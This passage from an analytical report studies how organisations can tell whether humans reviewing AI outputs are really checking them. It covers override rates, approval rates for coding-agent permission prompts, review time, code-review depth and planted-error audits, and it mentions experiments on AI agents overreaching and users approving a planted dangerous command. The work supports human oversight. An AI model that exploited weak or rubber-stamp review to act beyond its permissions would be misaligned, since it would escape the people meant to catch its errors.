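Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plant has three defences against a loss of electrical power, and that they fail independently with probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 20 and 1 in 50. When the power fails, the chance that all three defences also fail is 1 in 10,000. Now suppose the power fails and so does the first defence, but the second works and the reactor shuts down safely. Analysts treat the first failure as certain and multiply the other two probabilities, which gives 1 in 1,000. This is ten times the risk in an ordinary power failure, although the operators may see the event as a success.

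Some faults do no visible harm because nothing happens to test them. For example, a backup pump might be broken for three months before anyone notices. Analysts then estimate how much the fault increased the probability of core damage over that time. The NRC classes an event or fault as a precursor if the estimate is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

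Precursor analysis addresses the problem Rasmussen identified, because it assigns a risk estimate to a breached defence even when the breach has no visible effect. Unlike a simple count, it also avoids treating every near miss as equal. But the estimate may be wrong if the risk model omits a path to an accident or assumes that defences are more independent than they are. The estimates can hardly be checked against outcomes, because no American commercial reactor has suffered core damage since Three Mile Island. The programme is therefore a strong method of measuring lost margin, but it has not been shown to predict accidents.

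A simpler version could work in the claims office. The earlier example assumed that one wrong decision in 10,000 does serious harm. Suppose this is because the payments team stops 99 of every 100 wrong decisions it receives, and one in 100 of those it misses does serious harm. Before the drift, reviewers let through 24 wrong decisions a day, so about 14 get past the payments team in a quarter of 60 working days. After the drift, reviewers let through 71 a day, and about 43 get past the payments team each quarter. Serious cases would still be too rare to show the change, but the insurer could notice the increase from 14 to 43 if it audited enough payments to find these errors.

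### Flight data

Airlines measure lost margin more directly. In flight-data monitoring, an airline routinely collects recordings from its aircraft and uses software to flag flights that exceeded set limits, for example by approaching the runway too fast or descending too steeply. Analysts then look for patterns, such as an airport where crews often approach too fast, and the airline can change its training or procedures before an accident.

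This method improves on near-miss reports because it does not depend on a pilot noticing a problem and admitting to it, and because the airline knows how many flights it has monitored and can calculate a rate. If 30 of 1,000 approaches exceeded a limit last month and 60 of 1,000 did this month, the increase is unlikely to come from a change in people's willingness to report. The measurements also concern the right hazard. Hopkins observes that nobody in the airline industry would judge how safely aircraft fly by the staff injury rate.

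Airline accidents are so rare that a single airline cannot establish whether its rate of fast approaches predicts them. The case for monitoring fast approaches rests largely on physics. A faster aircraft needs more runway to stop, so a fast landing leaves less room for a wet surface or late braking. The connection between a quick review and a wrongly paid claim is less certain, since a review might be quick because the claim is simple.

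### Davis-Besse

Indicators can miss serious damage, as they did at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. In March 2002, workers repairing the reactor's steel lid found a large cavity in it. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracks, and the acid had corroded the steel down to a thin stainless-steel lining. Only that lining still held in the high-pressure cooling water there. If it had burst, the plant would have needed emergency cooling to prevent core damage.

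The NRC rated plants from green (best) through white and yellow to red on performance indicators such as unplanned shutdowns, the availability of safety systems and leaks of cooling water. Davis-Besse's indicators reportedly stayed green while the lid corroded. None of them directly measured the lid's condition, and the leak was too small to exceed the limit.

Staff had also found deposits of boric acid on the lid and had not fully removed them. Rust particles in the air clogged filters on the radiation monitors, which workers had to replace much more often than usual. Filter changes were a maintenance chore with no coloured rating, so they did not count against the plant. Like the cold equipment at Longford, the frequent changes were a warning that somebody had to recognise and investigate.

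The precursor programme gave no warning either. Its analysts classed the corrosion as a significant precursor only after workers had discovered the cavity, because precursor analysis measures the seriousness of known faults and cannot find hidden ones. The plant depended on inspection and on people's curiosity about the filters to detect the corrosion.

### What the better cases have in common

The more convincing indicators measured something close to the accident people wanted to prevent. Flight data shows how an aircraft landed and precursor analysis shows which defences remained, while a training log shows neither. BP's injury rate was accurate but measured the wrong hazard. For human review of AI, this again favours testing reviewers over counting how many have been trained.

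The better indicators also drew on a large and well-defined set of observations. An airline can record every flight, and the mining researchers had compulsory reports from thousands of mines. A voluntary count from one workplace is weaker because it is small and because people can change what they report, which they have a motive to do if managers judge them by the result. *The use and abuse of safety indicators* (Oswald, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) found that indicators commonly used in construction can be manipulated.

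Claims offices and similar operations have an advantage over a nuclear plant because they can observe their main defences at work far more often. The insurer handles 1,200 drafts a day, so it can do this thousands of times a month, whereas a plant may go years without needing some of its emergency systems. If a senior assessor rechecked 200 approved drafts, the insurer would expect to find about four wrong ones before the drift and 12 after it. But the insurer has nothing like the nuclear industry's risk models. It does not know how independent its reviewers are of the payments team, or which errors would do serious harm, so it cannot yet say how much a given fall in the catch rate matters.

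## Override and acceptance rates

The claims software already records every override, so collecting the override rate takes almost no extra work. When the rate falls, it is hard to tell whether reviewers are deferring to the AI or the AI has improved.

### What the override rate combines

The wrong drafts that reviewers catch contribute *e* × *c* to the override rate, and the correct drafts they change contribute (1 − *e*) × *f*. Together:

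override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

At the start of the running example this gives 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.098, so reviewers change 9.8% of drafts, or about 118 a day. Suppose that the rate then falls to 5.9%. Two very different changes could be responsible:

| | Start | Better AI | Weaker reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI error rate (*e*) | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Catch rate (*c*) | 80% | 80% | 41% |
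| False override rate (*f*) | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Override rate | 9.8% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Slip rate | 2.0% | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| Wrong decisions sent out per day | 24 | 12 | 71 |

(The override rate and the slip rate in the last column are both 5.9% by coincidence.) Reviewers change about 71 drafts a day in either case, so a manager who sees only the log cannot tell whether the number of wrong decisions has halved or almost tripled.

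A steady override rate can also hide a decline in review quality. If reviewers caught only 41% of the errors and made needless changes to 6.3% of the correct drafts, the override rate would still be 9.8%. A rising override rate may mean that more errors are getting through. If the AI's error rate rose to 15% and the reviewers worked as well as before, the override rate would rise to 13.7% and the slip rate to 3%.

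No particular override rate is the right target. Perfect reviewers would override every wrong draft and no correct ones, so their override rate would equal the AI error rate, which is 10% at the start. But reviewers who rejected one draft in ten at random would also have a 10% override rate, and they would let through 90% of the errors.

The override rate is also least sensitive to changes in the catch rate when errors are rare, because it changes by only *e* times as much. In the claims office, a fall of 39 percentage points in the catch rate lowers the override rate by 3.9 points. If only one draft in 500 were wrong, the same fall would lower the override rate by less than 0.1 points, which is too little to notice.

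### Telling a better AI from weaker reviewers

One way to resolve the ambiguity is to have a senior assessor decide a random sample of current claims without seeing the AI's drafts, which gives an independent estimate of the AI's error rate. Suppose the AI is still wrong 10% of the time and reviewers override 5.9% of drafts. Even if every override corrected an error, reviewers would catch at most 59% of the errors, and at least 4.1% of drafts would go out wrong. If the AI's error rate has fallen to 5%, the same override rate is compatible with reviewers catching every error. The estimate therefore gives only an upper limit on the share of errors that reviewers catch. It also depends on the assessor being right and the sample resembling current claims.

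Rechecking a sample of accepted drafts measures the harm more directly. The share found to be wrong would fall from 2.2% to 1.1% with the better AI and rise to 6.3% with the weaker reviewers.

The insurer would learn very little from auditing the overrides, even though there are fewer of them and each one records a disagreement. With the better AI, 68% of overrides correct a real error, and with the weaker reviewers 69% do. The errors that reviewers miss are all in the drafts they accepted.

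Auditing random samples of both overrides and accepted drafts is best, because the results determine every rate in the formula. The audits would show that the weaker reviewers caught errors in about 4.1% of all drafts, which they overrode, and missed errors in 5.9%, which they accepted. The AI error rate is the sum, 10%, and the catch rate is 4.1 divided by 10, or 41%.

Breaking the override rate down by type of case can reveal changes that are hard to see in the overall rate. Suppose that 1,000 of the 1,200 daily claims are simple, with an AI error rate of 6%, and 200 are complex, with an error rate of 30%. The overall error rate is still 10%. Reviewers might start to skim the complex claims and catch only 40% of the errors in them. Or the number of complex claims might fall to 72 a day while the total number of claims stays the same.

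| | Start | Reviewers skim complex claims | Fewer complex claims arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate, all claims | 9.8% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Override rate, simple claims | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Override rate, complex claims | 25.4% | 13.4% | 25.4% |
| Wrong decisions sent out per day | 24 | 48 | 18 |

The overall rate is the same in the last two columns, but the rate for complex claims differs. The insurer should define "complex" by something that neither the AI nor the reviewer controls, such as the number of documents the claimant sent. If the insurer used the AI's confidence score, a new version of the AI could change which claims count as complex.

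Even among complex claims, overrides might fall because the AI has become better at handling them. Comparing reviewers helps if the software assigns claims at random. All ten reviewers then face the same AI error rate, so if one reviewer's override rate falls well below the others', the cause is probably the reviewer. The comparison fails if they all become less careful at the same time, as they might after a team leader allows batch approval.

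The timing of a fall in overrides also helps identify its cause. If the supplier changes the AI only when it releases a new version, a slow decline between releases must come from the reviewers or the claims. A sudden fall on the day of a release suggests that the change in the AI is the cause, although reviewers may also relax because they have heard that the new version is better.

### Overrides of drug alerts

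Hospitals have the longest record of override rates. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the software checks the order against a database and may warn of an allergy, a harmful combination of drugs or a wrong dose. The doctor can then change the order or override the alert. *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, 2009) reviewed 17 papers and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of alerts, but only about a quarter of serious overdose warnings.

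These rates mean something different from the insurer's because here the software checks the doctor's orders, whereas in the claims office a person checks the software's drafts. The main danger is that a doctor overrides a valid alert, rather than that someone accepts a wrong draft. The same formula applies if *e* is the share of alerts that are false alarms, *c* the share of false alarms that doctors override, and *f* the share of valid alerts that they override. But the dangerous overrides are now (1 − *e*) × *f* of all alerts, so managers have to worry about a high override rate rather than a low one, although a high rate may only mean that the alerts are bad.

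One study in the review gives enough figures to distinguish between these explanations. At a New York teaching hospital, Oppenheim and colleagues examined alerts about incorrect doses for patients with kidney problems. About 39% of the alerts were false alarms. Doctors overrode 68% of all the alerts and 48% of the valid ones, which implies that they overrode nearly all of the false alarms. The overall rate alone would not show that doctors were very good at recognising false alarms but also dismissed almost half of the valid alerts.

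In another study, the override rate for alerts about definite drug allergies at a Boston teaching hospital rose from 49% to 73% over five years. Van der Sijs interpreted this as declining compliance. A survey she cites provides some support for that view, as 22% of general practitioners admitted overriding drug-interaction alerts without checking them. But the alerts may also have become less useful, for example if the allergy records were increasingly out of date.

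A later study of more than 150,000 allergy warnings in one American health system makes the second explanation plausible. According to a summary on AHRQ PSNet (2019), the patient-safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, clinicians overrode 81% of the warnings for hospital patients and 77% of those for outpatients. Independent reviewers judged more than 96% of the overrides appropriate.

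Nanji and colleagues examined several types of alert for outpatients. According to the National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, they covered 157,483 alerts and judged 53% of overrides appropriate on average. That average conceals large differences, which Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) set out in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies:

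| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but they were usually right to override the allergy alerts and wrong to override the kidney alerts. If the judged overrides were typical, doctors inappropriately dismissed about 6 of every 100 allergy alerts and about 69 of every 100 kidney alerts. A hospital that monitored only override rates would have missed this difference.

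Judgements of whether an override was appropriate depend on the criteria, which researchers developed separately for each study that Poly and colleagues reviewed. "Will monitor" was among the most common reasons that doctors gave for an override. Reviewers within a study usually agreed, but results varied greatly between studies. Nanji and colleagues considered 12% of drug-interaction overrides appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, which also covered outpatient care between 2009 and 2011, put the figure at 68%. That study sampled eight overrides from each of the 62 providers with the highest override rates, so the samples differed as well. An insurer that audits its reviewers will need to keep its criteria and sampling method constant, or a change in the results may come from a change in the audit.

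Findings also don't transfer safely from one hospital to another. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined two Saudi hospitals whose staff overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts. Allergy alerts were among those that clinicians most often overrode inappropriately, the opposite of the American result. The hospitals had no recorded reason for 37.7% of the overrides, which makes it harder to find out why.

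When the override rate is already high, it can rise very little, even if dangerous overrides become much more common. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors in one hospital overrode 92% of interaction alerts, and noted that rates elsewhere had stayed high for 20 years. Suppose that 90% of a hospital's alerts are false alarms, and that doctors override 99% of these and 30% of the valid ones. The override rate is then about 92%. If doctors began to override 60% of the valid alerts, the number of dangerous overrides would double, but the override rate would rise only to about 95%.

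The false-alarm share in that example may be plausible. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports an audit of 200 overridden and 182 accepted alerts, in which only 28 of the 382 (7.3%) were judged clinically relevant. The researchers chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of all alerts that are relevant may well be higher. Still, they examined accepted alerts as well as overridden ones, as the insurer would have to.

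A hospital could respond by switching off the alerts that doctors nearly always override. *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2008) found that doing so across a whole hospital was problematic, because doctors differ in their drug knowledge and departments differ in how they routinely monitor patients. A kidney specialist may have no use for a warning that a surgeon needs. This is another reason to break override rates down by reviewer and type of case before interpreting them.

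It is also unclear how high an override rate has to be before patients are harmed. Van der Sijs cites three studies in which doctors overrode 57%, 80% and 90% of alerts. Patients had adverse events after 2.3%, 6% and 2.5% of those overrides respectively, so harm did not rise consistently with the override rate. The studies covered different kinds of alert, which limits the comparison. She notes that Bates and colleagues proposed keeping override rates below 40% but did not explain the number.

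### Approving an AI agent's actions

AI agents create a similar stream of decisions. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. For certain actions, it shows a permission prompt that the user can approve or reject. As in the claims office, the main danger is that a person approves something harmful.

In an experiment, researchers know which requests are unsafe, so they can separately measure the catch rate (the share of unsafe requests that participants don't approve) and the false override rate (the share of legitimate requests that they don't approve). *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) measured both rates for several designs of approval prompt. With a conventional prompt, the catch rate was 45.0% and the false override rate was 8.3%. With the most informative design, they rose to 75.8% and 14.2%.

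Half of the requests in that experiment were unsafe. If only one in 100 were unsafe in ordinary use, users who behaved like the participants would reject about 8.7% of requests with the conventional prompt and 14.8% with the informative one. Nearly all of the increase would be needless rejections, because legitimate requests are so much more common. Only 0.3 percentage points of it would come from catching more unsafe requests, which is what matters for safety.

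Approval rates also depend on which requests reach a person. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants with ordinary human approval allowed 40.3% of the overreaching actions they saw. Another group wrote a policy in advance, saw only the actions that the policy referred to them, and allowed 66.8% of the overreaching ones. The policies had changed the set of requests that people saw, so the higher rate doesn't show that writing a policy made them careless. An organisation that introduces a filter should therefore start a new baseline.

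Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts in real use. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but argues that the high rate suggests many users approve them by reflex.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully users review commands. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, perfectly careful users would approve 99.9% of prompts, which is more than the actual users did. Users could also reject 3% of prompts and still approve every dangerous one. Distinguishing between these cases requires estimating how many commands are dangerous and auditing those that users approved.

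*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, cites an earlier approval rate of 93% for Claude Code. If Anthropic calculated both figures the same way, the rejection rate has fallen from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less vigilant, newer models may make fewer objectionable requests, or users may have changed their settings so that fewer requests trigger a prompt. The insurer's fall from 9.8% to 5.9% is hard to interpret for the same reason.

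Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before starting work, according to Anthropic, so they do not approve everything. They reject plans about 13 times as often as permission prompts, but this does not show that they examine plans 13 times as carefully. A plan describes a whole piece of work, and a user may reject one simply to ask for a different approach, whereas a permission prompt may concern a single command whose effects are hard to see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but reveals nothing about the code inside. A user could read that prompt attentively and still have no good reason to reject it.

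### Lost vigilance or supervision by exception

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows how supervision varies with users' experience. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, in which the agent acts without asking for permission. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

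Anthropic argues that auto-approval increases because users change how they supervise, although the increase alone would look like lost vigilance. New users approve each action in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

Anthropic's explanation can account for both increases. Suppose that users interrupt 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and 1% in the rest, and that both kinds of session have the same number of turns. If auto-approved sessions then grew from 20% to 40% of the total, the overall interruption rate would rise from 5% to 9%, with no other change in behaviour. Anthropic could test this explanation by checking whether interruptions are heavily concentrated in auto-approved sessions. If the rates were similar in both kinds of session, something else would have to explain the rise. Anthropic mentions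 one possible cause, which is that experienced users attempt harder tasks that need more human input.

The reasons for interrupting only partly support Anthropic's interpretation. In its analysis, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions. In another 17%, they interrupted because Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much, and in 7% they had already received enough help. Many interruptions therefore do not show that a user caught an error. Claude itself classified the reasons, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the underlying data by hand.

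The comparison between new and experienced users covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to auto-approve from the start. Researchers would need to follow the same users over time to find out whether experience changes behaviour.

Anthropic's data on its own staff are more useful because they include a measure of results. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This suggests that staff intervened less because the AI had improved. But the interventions were counted across all sessions, while the success rate covers only the hardest tasks. Claude also judged whether each task had succeeded, and a successful task can still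 leave behind a security flaw that nobody noticed.

Other evidence of lost vigilance is more direct. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through repeated prompts without looking at them closely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80. Because all the reports describe failures, they cannot show how often automatic approval causes harm. In an experiment described in Anthropic's August post, most of 1,053 paid testers approved a planted dangerous command.

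But the interviews also suggest that some practitioners changed their method deliberately. They confined the agent to a restricted workspace, let it act freely there, and required approval for anything outside. They also judged the same permission differently depending on the task and its scope. For these users, a high approval rate inside the workspace may be reasonable, because mistakes there can do little damage.

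The two explanations are compatible, since a user can supervise by exception while becoming worse at noticing the exceptions. The Decoder reports in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. That could be fine if nearly all of those turns are harmless, but the interruption rate doesn't show whether they are. Supervision by exception also works only if users notice a problem before it does damage. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release. A claims reviewer can't test a decision that way before it takes effect.

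Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people interpret these figures, because its product is more useful to customers if it can work for longer without interruption. In February it argued that experienced users still supervise their agents, and advised policymakers against requiring approval of every action. In August, when it announced that most users would no longer have to approve each action by default, it argued that users approve prompts by reflex. These accounts of users are quite different, but both support having fewer approval prompts. The figures may still be correct, but outside researchers would need access to the data to check them.

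Auto-approval also changes what an organisation can learn from the logs of such agents. An auto-approved session has a 100% acceptance rate by design, whether or not the user is watching. If the insurer let its reviewers switch to auto-approval, their overall override rate would fall because the software no longer prompted them for approval. The insurer should report auto-approved claims separately and audit the finished decisions.

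## Review time and depth of review

The override rate records what reviewers decided, but not whether they examined the draft first. Review time can sometimes show that they didn't, because nobody can check a document in less time than it takes to read it.

### Available, required and recorded time

The insurer's ten reviewers have a combined 60 hours a day to review 1,200 drafts, or 180 seconds per draft. If the insurer extended the AI to more types of claim and it produced 6,000 drafts a day, the same reviewers would have 36 seconds per draft. Managers need only a staff rota and a count of drafts to calculate this, so they can do it for a planned volume before the increase.

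Whether 36 seconds is enough depends on how long a thorough review takes, which the insurer could measure by timing experienced assessors as they carefully check a sample of drafts. Suppose they need 90 seconds for a simple claim and 450 for a complex one. With 1,000 simple and 200 complex claims a day, the average is 150 seconds, and the team has time for 1,440 thorough reviews. That is enough for all 1,200 drafts, but for only 24% of 6,000. If reviewers chose that 24% at random, caught 80% of the errors in it and approved the rest unread, they would catch about 19% of all errors. The insurer would then send out about 485 wrong decisions a day, compared with 24 at 1,200 drafts. In practice, reviewers would probably skim every draft, and this calculation doesn't show how many errors they would catch that way.

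A change in the mix of claims can have a similar effect. If 400 of the 1,200 claims were complex, thorough review would take 70 hours a day, 10 more than the team has. The available time would still be 180 seconds a draft, so the insurer has to update the required time as well.

The claims software also records how long each draft stays open. If drafts stay open for far less than the required time even though the team has enough capacity, reviewers may be skimming, or the assessors may have overestimated the time needed. If the total exceeds the time the team has available, the software must be counting something besides review. For example, an average of 300 seconds over 1,200 drafts adds up to 100 hours, but the team has only 60.

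Average review time can look adequate even when reviewers rush many of the drafts. Suppose reviewers spend 60 seconds on each of 900 drafts and 540 seconds on each of the other 300. The mean is still 180 seconds, but three-quarters of the drafts get less time than even a simple claim requires. A more useful indicator is the share of drafts that reviewers approve in less than the minimum time for that type of claim. The insurer should also look for approvals with identical timestamps, which indicate that someone approved several drafts at once.

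### Cigna's 1.2-second average

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a claims review process at the US health insurer Cigna. Software compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for the test or treatment claimed. If the diagnosis was not on the list, the software flagged the claim and a company doctor signed the denial. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that submitting 50 denials took ten seconds.

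The capacity calculation would have led to much the same conclusion without any timing data. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Working 40 eight-hour days with no other duties, the doctor would have had less than ten seconds for each claim.

Cigna called the coverage a gross mischaracterisation. It said that PxDx applied to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that 94% of the claims it covered were paid automatically, and that its denials were less than 1% of all claims. It added that the review took place after treatment, so nobody was refused care, and that a physician could resubmit a claim with a corrected code. Cigna also denied that the process used algorithms or AI. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims* reports that the company called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" in a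 motion to dismiss a later lawsuit.

In its published reply, Cigna says that medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match, but it does not mention the 1.2-second average, which is hard to reconcile with that statement. Nobody can open and read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, whether AI or a simple lookup table flagged the claim. Cigna could argue that a mismatched code is reason enough to deny payment, but then the doctor's signature adds no check beyond the software's.

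The review time does not show how many of the denials were wrong. Appeals would not have been a reliable measure either, since Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. One patient, a physician, appealed over a $350 blood test, and an outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test. Cigna could have noticed far sooner that its doctors were not reviewing these cases, because it already sent them monthly scorecards of how many they had handled.

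The former executive who led PxDx's development told ProPublica that doctors and nurses did not review these claims, and that having them do so would be an administrative burden. This was therefore not a case of drift. Review time can reveal that a check isn't happening, as it did here, but a decline from 180 seconds to 120 would be much harder to interpret.

### Coverage and depth in open-source software

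Software projects offer another way to measure depth of review. A developer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a colleague can comment on individual lines before someone merges it into the main code. On GitHub, the largest site for this work, anyone can read the comments on public projects.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing whether developers understand AI-written work, and uses GitHub data to show why such tests may be needed. The data cover 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations involved in AI development. The study compares October 2025 to June 2026 with the first quarter of 2024, before the AI coding agents that its method can detect came into use. Each quarter included between 54,000 and 162,000 merged changes.

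The researchers measured coverage as the share of merged changes that a person other than the author had reviewed. They measured depth as the number of reviewers' comments per 1,000 changed lines, using only the changes that somebody had reviewed. They also separated out 42 "fleet operators", accounts that had each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter.

| | Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | Reviewed by a person, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
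|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected | 77% | 79% | 3.96 | 1.82 |
| AI use detected | – | 71% | – | 1.44 |
| Fleet operators | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Coverage of changes without detected AI use stayed at about 80%, but their comment rate fell to 46% of its early 2024 level. The rate for AI-assisted changes was 36% of that baseline. The figures for 332 continuously active repositories were similar, at 52% and 36%, so the decline was not an effect of new projects joining the sample. It was gradual. For changes without detected AI use, the rate had already fallen to 72% of the baseline by October 2025, and it fell in most of the following months.

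Coverage can stay the same while depth of review falls, because a review counts the same whether the reviewer spends an hour on it or approves the change at a glance. Many projects also require approval before a change is merged, so a reviewer with twice as much code to check can't skip the approval but can read less carefully.

The steady 80% also applies to a shrinking share of the work, since changes without detected AI use fell from 95% of merged changes in early 2024 to 66% in June 2026. Across all three groups, coverage fell from about 76% to 68%, mostly because fleet operators submitted many more changes and people reviewed few of them. An organisation that reports coverage only for its traditional work would miss this decline.

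Most of the fall in comments per line came from changes getting longer. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the average reviewed change without detected AI use grew from about 366 lines to 603, while comments per change fell from about 1.45 to 1.10, a fall of 24%, compared with 54% per line. AI-assisted changes averaged about 772 lines and also received about 1.1 comments each. The lower rate per line may matter less if many of the extra lines are in automatically generated files, which the line counts include and reviewers may sensibly ignore. But longer changes may also contain more places where an error could go unnoticed.

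### What a comment can show

Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, because a reviewer may read every line, find nothing wrong and leave no comment. Only 20–26% of changes outside the fleet accounts received any comment on a specific line, and this count excludes reviewers' overall summaries. Discussion may also have moved to meetings or chat, and AI reviewers may now point out the minor faults that people used to mention.

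The comment rate is ambiguous in the same way as the override rate, because equally careful reviewers would have less to comment on if AI tools helped developers submit cleaner code. Bodkin and colleagues accept that changes in these measures don't prove poor understanding and that stable measures don't prove good understanding. They also could not identify all AI use. Many tools leave no trace in a project's records, so some of the code changes in the "no AI use detected" group were probably written with AI.

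The choice of denominator can reverse the result. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of the five AI agents it studied received more comments on average than changes written by people, and interpreted this as more active engagement by reviewers. It counted comments per change, so longer changes could explain some of the difference. Reviewers may also comment more when the code is worse.

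Some evidence suggests that a decline in review depth matters. Bodkin and colleagues cite 2014 research by McIntosh and colleagues in which participation in code review predicted the number of defects found after release. But that research predates AI agents, and the GitHub data do not measure how many faults reviewers missed.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence of how reviewers respond to rising volume. It analyses 196,212 changes by 802 developers at one mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of changes each of them merged within a year.

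Output per active developer rose from 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The total number of changes grew 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company relied increasingly on AI reviewers, and human review declined in both coverage and depth:

| Share of changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
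| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This is consistent with reviewers having a fixed amount of time for detailed work and simply approving the rest. The company could have anticipated the problem when it set the target, because doubling output without giving reviewers more time halves the time available for each change.

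Measures of the results hardly changed. The share of changes that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed earlier work fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. regard this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss defects, incidents and code that is difficult to maintain. A reversal, for example, happens only after someone has noticed a fault. The results could therefore mean that there is hidden damage, that AI reviewers catch most of what people used to catch, or that much of the earlier human review was unnecessary. A fall in review depth alone doesn't show which is true.

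Turnaround time was misleading because it improved when more changes bypassed detailed human review. The company's 90th-percentile turnaround time for merged changes peaked at about 66 hours during 2025 and then fell. For changes that received written comments from a person, it was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before volume rose. An insurer that measured the hours between a claim's arrival and its decision could make the same mistake, since most of that time is spent waiting rather than reading.

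Review coverage fell at this company but held for much of the open-source work, partly because the company deliberately allowed AI review and automatic approval for some changes. Coverage is not always high in open-source projects either. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most of the changes in its sample that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. An organisation therefore needs to measure both coverage and depth.

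### Fast experts, easy cases and idle screens

Expertise could explain why an assessor reviews a simple claim in 60 seconds rather than 90, but it cannot explain a review of 1.2 seconds. The insurer should therefore compare each reviewer's times with that reviewer's own earlier times. A new reviewer who speeds up over several months is probably learning. If all ten experienced reviewers speed up in the month after managers set a volume target, pressure is the more likely cause.

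Some cases also need less attention than others. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, in projects that merged some changes without review, 69% of AI agents' changes to tests went in unreviewed, but only 25% of their bug fixes did. For changes written by people, the rate varied only from 8% to 14% across types. This suggests that developers chose what to review based on perceived risk. That can be a good use of limited time, but only if they judge the risk correctly. The insurer could check its own reviewers' judgment by auditing a random sample of the claims they approve quickly. If the error rate is close to zero, short reviews are reasonable.

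A long review time is weaker evidence of a careful review than a short one is of a superficial review. A draft can stay open while the reviewer takes a phone call, and a confused reviewer may take longer than a competent one. The software could stop timing after two minutes without activity, though this would also exclude time spent thinking or reading a paper document. If managers set a minimum time, reviewers can meet it by leaving the draft open.

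Reviewers can also spend enough time, feel confident in their decisions and still miss faults. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which using AI to learn a new programming library impaired developers' understanding and their ability to read and debug code. Reviewers who lost skill in this way could spend as long as before on each change and catch fewer errors. Spending longer also doesn't help if the fault is somewhere they don't look, as with the invented policy exclusion in the earlier example.

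## Testing reviewers with planted errors and unaided work

An organisation can test whether its reviewers catch errors by planting known faults in the work they review. If the insurer planted 100 faulty drafts over a month and reviewers stopped 80 of them, it would estimate the catch rate at 80%.

The insurer knows the right answer to a planted error in advance, so it can estimate the reviewers' catch rate, which it can't do from review logs. Random audits can also reveal the catch rate, but they take a lot of work when errors are rare. If one draft in 500 were wrong, a senior assessor would have to decide about 50,000 claims to find 100 of the AI's own errors, whereas planting 100 errors only requires preparing them.

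The result applies only to the kinds of fault that the insurer planted. It doesn't measure how often the AI is wrong, so the insurer needs a separate estimate of that to calculate the slip rate.

### Designing the test

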